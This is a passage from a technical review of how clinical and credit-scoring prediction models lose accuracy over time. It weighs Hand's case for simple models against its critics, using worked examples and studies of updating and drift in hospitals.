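Combining old and new records made a large difference in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, by Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021). They fitted a logistic regression for death within a year of a lung transplant to American records from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second. The table compares updates that used a single quarter's data with updates that used the latest two years. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted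 probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Strategy | Brier score, one quarter | AUC, one quarter | Brier score, two years | AUC, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| New intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.113 | 0.608 |
| New intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.113 | 0.607 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.114 | 0.600 |
| Refitting | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.113 | 0.602 |

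One quarter's data contained about 60 deaths, or four for each of the 15 numbers that refitting had to estimate. Refitting on so few deaths was no better than leaving the model alone, but refitting on two years of data was about as good as recalibration. Closed testing also did poorly with one quarter of data, where five of its 12 updates were full refits. A procedure designed to prevent overfitting can therefore still overfit when an organisation applies it repeatedly to small samples.

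Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that more frequent updating works better, but no hospital could have followed their quarterly schedule. They tested each updated model on patients from the next quarter, before the one-year outcomes of the patients used for the update would have been known. In practice, each update would have come about a year later.

Two recent Australian and paediatric studies compared retraining schedules for opaque or frequently retrained models that predict hospital admission from emergency departments.

 

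In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on 2016 and 2017 records from a hospital near Perth and tested them on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model's forecast of the beds needed each day was off by an average of 7.4. Retraining every quarter reduced the error to 4.5 beds, and retraining every six months reduced it to 4.0, with no significant difference between the schedules. Retraining also raised the AUC from 0.875 to about 0.89.

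Recalibration alone would be unlikely to produce that gain in AUC, because it doesn't change how patients are ranked within each period. But every retrained model used all the earlier records, so it had both more and newer training data than the frozen one, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Williams and colleagues also didn't test a new intercept, which might have removed much of the error in the bed forecasts with far less effort.

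*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* tested shorter intervals. The frozen model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed error rose from 2.7 to 10.6. With weekly retraining, the AUC in 2024 was 0.838 and the bed error was 1.8. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly over the whole period, so retraining every week added little.

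### Updates that make predictions worse

Updating can harm a model when nothing has changed. In a simulation with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than no updating did. Each update replaced a correct number with an estimate that contained sampling error.

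A correction based on the whole population can also worsen predictions for a group whose risk has not changed. Suppose that half of each risk group in the 1,000 patients are women, and the odds of the event halve for men only. The model still correctly predicts 40 events among the women. Refitting the intercept to all the patients lowers every prediction, so the model then predicts about 31 events among the women and underestimates their risk. In the veterans' data, Davis and colleagues found that updates narrowed the performance gaps between groups in some cases and widened them in others.

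A model can also be updated on outcomes that its own predictions have changed. In *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues (2023) observe that the better a model is at improving outcomes, the faster it is likely to degrade. In the earlier example, doctors gave the 200 high-risk patients a treatment that halved their risk to 10%. A model refitted to those outcomes will predict 10% for similar patients. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 15%, it will not treat these patients. Their risk will return to 20%, and 40 in every 200 will have the event instead of 20.

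The hospital could avoid this by recording who received the treatment and predicting each patient's risk without it. But if the hospital treated every patient with a high score, the recent data don't show how such patients fare without treatment. The analyst would have to use records from before the hospital introduced the model, which may be out of date, or results from a trial of the treatment.

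## Why a simple model might age better or worse than a complex one

Correcting a deployed model takes recent outcomes and staff time, so it would help to know which kinds of model will need the least correction. Some statisticians expect simple models to last longer because they leave out details that may soon change. The opposing argument is that a simple model may be accurate only for the mix of cases it was fitted to, and so would lose accuracy when that mix changes.

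### Hand's argument for simple models

David Hand, a statistician who has worked extensively on credit scoring, set out the case for simple models. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, reasons as follows:

1. Most of the predictive gain comes from the first, simple steps of modelling.
2. Later refinements capture finer details of the population that supplied the training data.
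3. That population changes before or during the model's use, and fine details are less likely to persist than broad patterns.
4. The refinements may therefore be worth nothing in practice.

Hand illustrates the first step with d predictors that all have correlation τ with the outcome and ρ with one another. Together they explain this share of the variation in the outcome:

dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If predictors each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with each other, one predictor explains 25% of the variation in the outcome. A second adds 8.3 percentage points, a third 4.2 and a fourth 2.5, because each new predictor mostly repeats information in the others. But Stine (2006), in *Comment*, constructs an example in which each predictor adds more than the one before. Four predictors, all equally correlated with the outcome, explain 3%, 11%, 24% and finally 100% of the variation as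 they are added, because their errors cancel completely only when all four are present.

Real datasets mostly fit Hand's pattern. He took ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, an old method that classifies cases by a weighted sum of their features, with the best result he could find in the literature. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, reports similar results for decision trees on 15 datasets. One level of branches raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points on average, and a second level added 5.4. In four of the datasets, however, the second level added more than the first.

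In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) interprets Hand's ten datasets differently. On six of them, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method. On one, guessing was wrong 76.0% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The linear method achieved 91% of the best method's improvement over guessing but still made nearly six times as many errors. Friedman points out that if a machine that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the misdirected mail costs twice as much to handle. He also notes that error rates can hide the benefits of a flexible model, because they don't measure how accurate its probabilities are.

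Hand's *Rejoinder* (2006) accepts the example of postal codes, where he expects little drift. In a population that changes quickly, he would not put much trust in a reduction in errors from 0.1% to 0.01%, even though it is tenfold, because a slight shift could outweigh it.

### Drift in a bank's loan records

To show that populations change, Hand used records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. About 9% turned out to be bad customers. A classifier built on slightly earlier data and then left unchanged became less accurate over the period.

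Hand then compared a linear discriminant with a decision tree. He fitted both to 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers and tested them on every second customer up to the 60,000th, weighting errors so that good and bad customers counted equally. The tree was better at first, but its lead faded noticeably from around the 40,000th customer.

The bank could not have used either model much before then, because it had to wait 24 months to learn which loans were good. At an average of about 1,560 loans a month, roughly 37,500 more customers would have arrived during that wait. The bank would therefore have introduced the tree at about the time the tree's advantage began to disappear.

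This is limited evidence for a general rule because it comes from one bank and one pair of models, and the training sample probably contained only about 220 bad customers. Hand gives no margin of error for the difference between the models and does not separate changes in P(X) from changes in P(Y|X). He claims that the tree's lead shrank, but not that the linear model overtook it.

Stine had expected more real examples of complex models failing. He offers one case of drift from his own work, a model for choosing job applicants. It took two years to learn which employees had succeeded, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also redesigned its application form around the questions the model used. But Stine doubts that any model would have worked well after these changes, so the case is not evidence that simple models age better.

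Hand replies that he is in a Catch-22. If he showed a simple model beating a complex one under drift, critics could always build an even more elaborate model designed for that drift. His claim is about standard models whose developers did not foresee the change. Researchers can still test this claim by freezing standard simple and complex models and tracking their performance for years.

Lenders' habits also support Hand's view. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, writes in *Comment* that the oldest data behind a score are commonly three years old when a lender starts to use it, and that the score may stay in use for another three to five years. Practitioners tend to believe that the separate effects of features are more stable than interactions between them, so they include an interaction only if they can explain why it should last. Gayler presents this as a professional belief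 and gives no measurements.

### How much of a refinement has to last

A short calculation shows when a refinement stops being worthwhile. Suppose a simple model captures a main pattern that never changes, and a complex model adds a correction h(x) that was exactly right for the training population. Let v be the average of h(x)². After drift, the correct adjustment is c·h(x), so c is the share of the refinement that still holds. Apart from noise that no model could predict, the mean squared errors are

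- simple model: c²v
- complex model: (1 − c)²v

If 80% of the refinement survives, the errors are 0.64v for the simple model and 0.04v for the complex one. If only 20% survives, the two figures swap. The complex model is better if more than half of the refinement survives, or somewhat more than half if it also contains sampling error. So Hand's argument holds only if the fine details change a lot.

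A developer can also apply only a fraction s of the correction. The error is then (c − s)²v, which is zero when s equals c. Shrinking the correction is a form of regularisation, which restricts how closely a model fits its training data.

Hand argues that older methods are less vulnerable to drift because they are simpler. Friedman's main objection is that a developer can use regularisation to restrict a modern method just as severely. Almost all modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the data, from making the same prediction for everybody to fitting very closely. Friedman sees no reason to expect one heavily regularised method to survive drift better than another unless something is known about the drift. Some older methods also restrict the fit too little. Ordinary logistic regression, for example, fails completely when there are many more predictors than cases.

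Developers usually choose the amount of regularisation by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing. The held-out cases come from the old population, where the whole refinement still holds. Friedman therefore warns that cross-validation will lead to too little regularisation if the population is going to drift, and advises regularising more heavily.

Hand agrees, but replies that if nobody knows how much regularisation is needed, there is no reason to expect a heavily regularised modern method to beat a simple old one. The calculation suggests this is too pessimistic. If more than a quarter of the correction survives, a developer who applies half of it does better than one who drops it.

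As a compromise, Gayler suggests fitting a linear model first, then fitting a tree to its errors. He thinks this limits how far the combined model can deteriorate, because the linear model is more stable and contributes most of the prediction. The limit is guaranteed only if the lender also caps the size of the tree's corrections.

For some kinds of drift, developers can work out in advance whether a simple or complex model will perform better. Holte describes cost curves, which plot the expected cost of a classifier's errors against a combined measure of the outcome rate and the cost of each type of error. On Japanese credit data, a one-level tree had a lower expected cost than a larger tree when this measure was above about 0.45, and the larger tree had a lower expected cost below that. A lender expecting label shift could use the curves to choose between the two trees. Holte acknowledges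 that this method does not work when the features of cases within a class change.

### When a simple model has the wrong shape

Hand describes an exception to his argument. A change in the mix of cases does not harm a model that includes every relevant predictor and can represent the true P(Y|X). He adds that it would take a brave person to claim that both conditions held. But a simple model is less likely to be able to represent the true P(Y|X), and a model that can't is misspecified.

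Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and the training inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is y = x − 1/6. The table shows the mean squared error of this line and of a decision tree with many small branches when the inputs later shift.

| Inputs in use | Line | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0056 | Near 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.0151 | Near 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.34 | 2.53 |
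| 1 to 2, if y levels off at 1 | 0.19 | Near 0 |

When the inputs move to between 0.9 and 1, the line's error nearly triples, although P(Y|X) has not changed. The line was fitted to balance overestimates in the middle of the old range against underestimates at both ends, and now every case is at one end. The tree learned the curve in that region, so the shift does not hurt its accuracy.

Flexibility does not offer this protection outside the old range. The tree predicts about 1 for every input above 1, while the line keeps rising, so the line does better. If the true curve had levelled off at 1, the tree would have been right. The training data contain no information about whether the curve would keep rising or level off.

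The best line for inputs between 0.9 and 1 is about 1.9x − 0.90, so refitting would almost double the slope. An analyst comparing coefficients over time could easily mistake this change for concept drift. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) explain in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that when the true relation is curved, the slope of the best line depends on where the inputs fall. According to *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018), the best line is the same for every input distribution if the true relation is straight. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a regression of any type as misspecified if its best fit depends on the input distribution.

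Developers can check for this before deployment by fitting separate lines to different ranges of the input and comparing their slopes. A line fitted to inputs below 0.5 has a slope of 0.5, and one fitted to inputs above 0.5 has a slope of 1.5. Such a large difference is a sign that covariate shift could harm the model.

If developers know the new inputs but not the outcomes, they can use importance weighting. This multiplies the influence of each old case by how much more common its inputs have become:

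w(x) = new density of x / old density of x

In the example, old cases between 0.9 and 1 get a weight of 10 and all others get 0, so the fit produces the better line. This weighting also discards nine-tenths of the data, and there are no old cases to reweight for inputs between 1 and 2.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, credit Shimodaira (2000) with showing that a model with a fixed form needs importance weighting if it is misspecified, but not otherwise. They prove a similar result for a family of flexible models. These too can be misspecified, for example if they assume a smooth curve when the risk jumps at a threshold. But extra flexibility usually brings a model closer to the true relation, which makes covariate shift less harmful.

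Flexibility doesn't help when a simple model already has the right form. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems where the model has the right form, no method beats ordinary fitting by more than a constant factor. If the true relation were a straight line with some noise, the paper's formula implies that sampling error would be seven times as large for inputs between 1 and 2 as for inputs between 0 and 1, but it would still become negligible with enough training data. In the x² example, however, no amount of data from the old range would reduce the line's error of 1.34.

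Noise can make a model with the wrong form look like the better choice. Suppose y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a developer has 500 training cases. A tree with 20 equal branches has an average error of about 0.0103 beyond the noise, compared with 0.0066 for a line, so the line would tend to do better on held-out data. If the inputs move to between 0.9 and 1, the tree's error is about 0.0108 and the line's is 0.0168. Hand found the reverse in the loan records; the result differs here because the inputs have changed while the fine detail has stayed the same.

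### Equally accurate models that age differently

Two models of the same type can also age differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a modelling procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed used in training, then determines which one an organisation deploys.

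In the earlier example of blood pressure readings from two arms, a model with weights of 0.6 and 0 gave nearly the same predictions as one with weights of 0.3 and 0.3. If the monitor on the first arm starts reading 10 units too high, the first model's score rises by 6 and the second's by 3. Held-out data from before the fault would not have shown which model was safer.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 neural networks to predict kidney injury from American veterans' hospital records. The networks differed only in their random seeds and in the type of one component. On ordinary test data, they scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a normalised measure of how well a model finds true cases without too many false alarms. The researchers then shifted the time of day of every record in the test data and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks did worse, and their scores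 spread further apart. Two networks that differed only in their seed also changed their decisions for mostly different patients.

Any model that fitted the pneumonia data well was likely to learn the asthma pattern, but with underspecification, some equally accurate models avoid the fragile pattern. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney data and got the same accuracy on ordinary test data, so making a model safer may not reduce its accuracy.

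Simple models can be underspecified too. The same researchers built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each time choosing different variants from clusters of variants that nearly always occur together. The scores were about equally accurate for British patients, but their accuracy varied much more for patients of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the score that worked best for British patients was little better for the other patients than picking one at random.

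Even a formula with two parameters can have this problem. In a standard epidemic model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. A β of 0.6 with a D of 2 and a β of 0.2 with a D of 10 both give growth of 0.1 a day, so early case counts can't distinguish them. But infections peak at about 1.5% of the population in the first version and 15% in the second. Both versions are easy to read, but choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

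One possible rule is to choose the simplest of the models that fit equally well. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory, based on work with image generators, in which this rule finds the true model. The theory assumes that the true model is the simplest by a chosen mathematical measure, which may be false. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) cites studies in which a preference for simple functions led models to rely on patterns that did not hold elsewhere. In the pneumonia data, "asthma lowers the risk" is a simpler rule than one that accounts for intensive care, but the simpler rule fails when care changes.

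### Simplicity, transparency and regularisation

A model is simple if it can represent only uncomplicated relations. Simplicity differs from transparency, which is whether people can read the model, and from regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits the training data. People often treat the three as the same thing when they argue about how models age.

These properties often occur together, but they don't have to. The formula a + bx + cx² is nearly as easy to read as a straight line, and it would have fitted the x² example perfectly. An additive model would also have learned the curve, so the example shows a limit of straight lines rather than of transparent models in general. A neural network can be regularised so heavily that it predicts almost the same values as a logistic regression, but it is still unreadable. A thousand boosted trees with one split each look opaque, but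 each tree uses only one feature, so their sum is an additive model that an analyst can plot.

Hand mentions interpretability only as a separate reason to prefer simple models, and notes that the law sometimes requires it in credit scoring. His argument about drift does not depend on it. Two frozen models that always give the same predictions lose accuracy at the same rate, even if only one is interpretable. Interpretability can help a model stay accurate only if people use it, for example to remove a fragile term before deployment or correct one afterwards.

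The arguments have different implications for studies that follow frozen models over time:

| Cause of lost accuracy | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fine details of P(Y\|X) change | The complex model's lead shrinks or reverses, and stronger regularisation slows its decline |
| Inputs move within the old range | A misspecified simple model can lose accuracy while a flexible one holds up |
| Inputs move outside the old range | Either model may do worse, depending on the true relation there |
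| Conditions change in a way that separates equally accurate models | Models of the same type spread apart |
| All risks rise or fall together | Both models lose calibration, and their ranking by AUC changes little |

A study of one simple and one complex model can't easily show why one declines faster than the other. If the complex model declines faster, the cause may be its flexibility, weak regularisation or an unlucky random seed. To tell these apart, researchers would need to fit several versions of each model with different seeds and amounts of regularisation, and record how the inputs changed.

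A model whose accuracy declines more slowly can still be the worse one to use. If a tree's error rate rises from 10% to 14% while a linear model's rises from 15% to 16%, the tree has aged worse but still makes fewer errors.

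## Comparisons over time in clinical prediction

Hospital records are well suited to testing whether simple models stay accurate longer than complex ones, because they cover many years and include outcomes such as death. The clinical studies below all followed natural drift instead of introducing artificial changes to the data. This makes their results realistic, but it also makes the causes of any decline harder to establish.

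### Seven methods in American veterans' hospitals

Two studies used admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. In the kidney injury study mentioned earlier, researchers fitted seven regression and machine-learning models to admissions from 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) fitted seven models to 2006 admissions to predict death within 30 days, and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Both studies included logistic regressions, a random forest and a neural network.

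Every model kept its discrimination in both studies, so the differences were in calibration. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis covering both outcomes, reports that all the models increasingly overpredicted risk, but that calibration drifted less in the random forests and neural networks than in the regressions. The exception was an L2-penalized logistic regression, which did about as well as the random forest at predicting deaths. Davis and colleagues found that the neural network's calibration for deaths was stable, whereas the thesis describes some deterioration for every method.

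A falling event rate explains why models of every type came to overpredict. Van Calster and colleagues report that the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the study. If the mix of patients had stayed the same, any model calibrated to the initial rate would have been predicting 24% too many cases by the end. But the patients were getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. These changes would tend to widen the gap between predicted and observed cases, as similar changes did for EuroSCORE.

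Some models drifted more than others, and a falling event rate doesn't explain why. The thesis found that the calibration of the kidney injury models diverged when the associations between predictors and outcome changed. It attributes the differences between the mortality models to case mix, the kinds of patients admitted. Random forests, neural networks and the L2-penalised regression were less sensitive to changes in case mix than the other regressions.

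A change in case mix alone can spoil a regression's calibration. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and two chronic conditions are far more dangerous together than separately, but the regression gives each condition one weight and has no term for the combination.

| Conditions | True risk | Regression's prediction | Patients at first | Patients later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 1.7% | 700 | 500 |
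| One | 4% | 5.9% | 200 | 400 |
| Both | 20% | 18.1% | 100 | 100 |

At first the regression predicts 42 deaths and 42 occur, because its errors cancel out. Later, more patients have exactly one of the two conditions, and the regression overestimates the risk for these patients. It now predicts about 50 deaths and 46 occur, although the risk for each kind of patient has not changed. A forest that had learned the risk for each combination of conditions would still be calibrated, as would a regression with one extra term for having both conditions.

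This is the weakness of misspecified simple models described in the previous section, and it fits the veterans' results better than Hand's prediction that the details captured by complex models would be the first to go out of date. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the L2-penalised regression has the same form as an ordinary one and would miss the same combinations. The two differ only in how they choose their coefficients. An L2 penalty makes the fitting procedure minimise

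−log-likelihood + λ(β₁² + β₂² + … + βₖ²)

where a larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. The penalty also spreads weight among correlated predictors. In the earlier example of blood pressure readings from two arms, weights of 0.6 and 0 give a penalty of 0.36λ, while weights of 0.3 and 0.3 give only 0.18λ. The second model was also the less affected by a faulty monitor. Whether this is why the penalised regression held up in the veterans' data is unknown.

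The thesis concludes that regression models need more frequent evaluation and updating than machine-learning models. Its result for L2-penalised regression suggests a narrower conclusion, since a hospital predicting deaths might have gained much of the random forest's stability by fitting its regression differently.

### British heart surgery from 2017 to 2019

Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, compared models on 227,087 heart operations, 2.76% of which ended in death, at 42 British hospitals. They fitted five models to operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them, without updates, on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. All five used the 18 predictors in EuroSCORE II, the logistic regression that succeeded EuroSCORE. The researchers also tested the published EuroSCORE II.

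The combined score was the geometric mean of five measures: the AUC, the F1 score, one minus the Brier score, one minus the expected calibration error, and the net benefit. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predictions. Net benefit is a credit for correctly flagged patients minus a penalty for false alarms.

The first two columns of figures in the table come from a straight line fitted to each model's monthly combined scores. The third compares the combined scores in the first three months of 2017 and 2019, and the last gives the trend in the AUC alone. XGBoost is a widely used type of boosted trees, and a support vector machine finds the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin.

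| Model | Combined score at start | Change per month | Fall, early 2017 to early 2019 | Change in AUC per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.753 | −0.000685 | 0.0244 | −0.00038 |
| Logistic regression | 0.742 | −0.000696 | 0.0205 | −0.00093 |
| XGBoost | 0.755 | −0.000720 | 0.0288 | −0.00068 |
| Neural network | 0.741 | −0.000830 | 0.0272 | −0.00140 |
| Support vector machine | 0.658 | −0.000625 | 0.0183 | −0.00087 |
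| EuroSCORE II | 0.484 | −0.000847 | 0.0142 | −0.00060 |

XGBoost and the random forest had the highest combined scores throughout, but the ranking by rate of decline depends on the measure. EuroSCORE II declined fastest by monthly trend but slowest when early 2017 is compared with early 2019. Logistic regression's AUC fell more than twice as fast as the random forest's, yet it was the only model whose calibration error did not increase significantly, and by March 2019 it had the best calibration.

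Even that calibration result is uncertain. The monthly trend lines for the random forest, neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression all start with an error of about 0.01, but the same models had errors of only 0.003 to 0.004 over the whole test period. Much of the monthly error is therefore probably sampling noise, since an average month contained only about 70 deaths.

The combined score is also hard to interpret. About three-quarters of the logistic regression's decline seems to come from its F1 score, judging from the reported trends. F1 falls when deaths become rarer, even if the model ranks patients just as well, because more of the patients it flags survive, as a share of the total flagged. A falling combined score may therefore reflect safer surgery as well as a worse model.

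Dong and colleagues report strong evidence that every model declined, with p-values below 0.0001, but this looks too confident. They measured uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random resamples of the test patients, and XGBoost's overall score varied between resamples with a standard deviation of about 0.005. One month has about a 27th as many patients, so its score should have a standard error of roughly 0.005 × √27, or 0.026. For a straight line through 27 equally spaced months, the standard error of the monthly change is then

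0.026 / √1638 ≈ 0.0006

where 1638 is the sum of the squared distances, in months, from the middle month. The measured declines were between 0.0006 and 0.0008 a month, so any one of them could plausibly have come from chance. The very small p-values probably arise from treating resamples of the same patients as independent evidence. Comparisons between models are more precise than this, because every model scored the same patients. Even so, the difference between the random forest and logistic regression was only 0.000011 a month, which would amount to 0.0013 after ten years.

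EuroSCORE II's result is weak evidence about whether transparent models deteriorate over time. Its coefficients were older than those of the other models and came from different patients, and nobody refitted them to the British data. The logistic regression that the researchers refitted, using the same predictors, scored far higher and declined at about the same rate as the random forest.

The study also reports an expected calibration error of 0.359 for EuroSCORE II, which is inconsistent with the model's predicted risks. An error that large means that predictions were off by 36 percentage points on average. But the mean predicted risk was about 3% among patients who survived and 12% among those who died, or a little over 3% overall. With a death rate of 2.76%, the average error could not exceed about 6 points. The researchers may have rescaled the scores before testing them. Rescaling would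 not affect the AUC, which declined more slowly for EuroSCORE II than for the refitted logistic regression.

The researchers also looked for drift in the importance of each predictor by fitting new XGBoost models for every month of the test period and calculating Shapley attributions. Sharp changes in the importance of age, the urgency of the operation and the type of procedure roughly coincided with falls in the combined score. The mix of operations changed at about the same times, so the models may have been applied to patients whose outcomes they predicted less well. However, with about 70 deaths a month, both importance and performance would fluctuate a good deal even without drift, and the researchers matched the changes by inspecting plots rather than with a formal test.

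### Logistic models that age at different rates

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, kept the form of the model constant and varied how they trained it. They used records of patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, to predict suicide attempts in the following year. The predictors were age, gender, race and 103 features such as diagnoses and medications. Every model was logistic, and the researchers compared five ways of estimating the coefficients:

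- Current year only: fit the model to the latest year's patients.
- Pooled: fit it to all patients up to that year.
- TransGLM: fit it to the latest year, but pull its coefficients towards those of similar earlier years.
- Maximin: combine the models from different years to guard against the worst case among them.
- ADAPT, the researchers' own method, which also guards against a worst case but excludes implausible ones.

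ADAPT first fits a separate model to each year. It then forms weighted averages of the models' coefficients and keeps only those that predict well for a held-out set of current patients. These averages represent plausible future relations between the predictors and the outcome. Finally, it chooses the coefficients with the best worst-case performance across these possible relations. The method assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present, so it offers no protection against a change unlike anything in the records.

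The researchers measured ageing by comparing an old model with a new one on the same year's patients. For a model trained Δ years before year t, the loss is

(AUC of the new model − AUC of the old model) / (AUC of the new model − 0.5)

They averaged this over all the available years. The table gives the mean AUC for patients from the training year and the average drop in AUC after eight years. The next column gives the AUC of an eight-year-old model, estimated from those two figures. The last gives the standard deviation of the coefficients across training years, averaged over ten influential features.

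| Training method | AUC when new | Loss after eight years | Approximate AUC after eight years | Variation in coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year only | 0.763 | Over 17% | 0.72 or less | 0.179 |
| Pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% | 0.76 | 0.106 |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 18.0% | 0.74 | 0.114 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 5.2% | 0.72 | 0.044 |
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% | 0.79 | 0.086 |

Models of the same form lost between 5% and 18% of their discriminating power, depending on how the researchers estimated the coefficients. Maximin's performance declined most slowly, but it started so low that an eight-year-old ADAPT model would probably still outperform a new maximin model. Maximin's coefficients also varied least from year to year, largely because the method shrinks them, which weakens real signals as well as unstable ones.

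Some of the loss may not be due to drift. A pooled model from 2012 has fewer years of training data than one from 2020, so it would probably do worse even if nothing had changed. The same applies to the other methods that use earlier years. The study also can't show level drift, because the researchers measured only the AUC and kept 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one, which fixes the event rate at 4.8% in every year.

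The records span the 2015 switch to ICD-10 codes. Xiong and colleagues grouped the old and new codes into shared diagnostic categories, but this may not have removed the break entirely. For patients from 2020, TransGLM had an AUC of 0.850 when trained on data up to 2016 but 0.833 when trained on data up to 2015, while ADAPT's AUC fell only from 0.869 to 0.863. The change of codes is a plausible cause of the lower AUCs, but the training data for those models also ended a year earlier.

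When the researchers applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT again lost the least in the first two years, at 2.6%. TransGLM lost 24.8% there after eight years, so the ranking of the methods was not specific to Boston. But a logistic regression with more than a hundred features is barely transparent, so the study is evidence about training methods and doesn't show that shorter models would last as long.

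### Opaque models in two German hospitals

The performance of the same kind of opaque model can also change differently over time at different hospitals. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* applied one automated procedure at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre. At each hospital, the procedure trained three transformers, a type of neural network, to predict delirium, sepsis and kidney injury. The researchers then simulated deployment by testing the models on records from later years, up to 2021.

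No AUC changed significantly between years. At the community hospital, however, the sepsis model raised an alert for 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. Staff would have received about ten alerts per case of sepsis instead of about seven, while the AUC fell only from 0.963 to 0.956. The researchers suspect that alerts rose because patients' records were getting longer and gave the models more observations.

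Records also became longer at the specialist centre, but alert rates barely changed. The two hospitals used the same training procedure, so a study of only one would have been misleading about how such models behave over time. The rise at the community hospital began before the coronavirus pandemic, so the pandemic alone can't explain it.

The researchers found no significant change in net benefit and concluded that the models had kept their clinical usefulness. That result depends on the weight given to false alarms, so a ward that received 45% more sepsis alerts might have judged the model differently. The study also had no transparent model for comparison, so it can't show whether a short regression, which would not use every new observation, would have avoided the increase.

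### Evidence that favours logistic regression

Other clinical comparisons have found that logistic regression keeps its calibration better than complex models, contrary to the results from the veterans' hospitals. Dong and colleagues mention their earlier study at a single British hospital, in which logistic regression had less calibration drift than a random forest, while a neural network was poorly calibrated.

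*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye et al., 2025) reviews a Japanese study of about 75,000 admissions to 38 hospitals. The study's researchers fitted models to admissions from 2015 to 2017 and tested how well the models predicted 30-day readmission in 2018 and 2019. Logistic regression had a calibration slope of about 1. Random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93, so their predictions were slightly too extreme. The boosted trees still had the best Brier score, which suggests that their better ranking of patients outweighed the calibration error.

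The Japanese result shows how well calibrated the models were in later years, but not how fast their calibration declined. A calibration slope of 0.9 could mean that a model has drifted, or that it overfitted its training data and would have had the same slope immediately after training. To tell the two apart, a study has to measure each model's calibration soon after training and again later.

The review by Alabi and colleagues calls for some caution because they did not use a formal tool to assess the risk of bias, and they interpret a calibration slope of 1.567 as severe overestimation. A slope above 1 actually means that predictions are too close together, and whether the model overestimates risk overall depends on the intercept. Many of the studies they cite also test models at other hospitals rather than in later years, so poor performance in those studies does not necessarily mean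 that a model has become less accurate over time.

They also describe a foundation model for health records, a large network that developers first train on many patients' records and then adapt to particular tasks. Its developers used data from 2.57 million patients. When few labelled cases were available, the model discriminated about 13% better than the alternatives, and it matched boosted trees while using less than 1% of the labels. This could be valuable after drift, when a hospital has few recent outcomes to retrain on. But the study did not fully report calibration, and a model that needs fewer labels for each update may still need updating just as often.

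### Starting level and rate of decline

The studies differ in most of the respects that could affect how models age.

| Setting | Models compared | Longest time after training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US veterans' hospitals | Regressions, random forests, neural networks | Nine years | Opaque models kept calibration better, but so did one penalised regression |
| British heart surgery | Logistic regression and four machine-learning models | 27 months | Order of decline depended on the measure |
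| Boston mental health patients | Five types of logistic model | Eight years for average losses | Training method strongly affected ageing |
| German hospitals | Neural networks only | Four years | AUC stable, alerts increased at one hospital |
| Japanese hospitals | Logistic regression, trees, neural networks | Two years | Logistic regression best calibrated, boosted trees had best Brier score |

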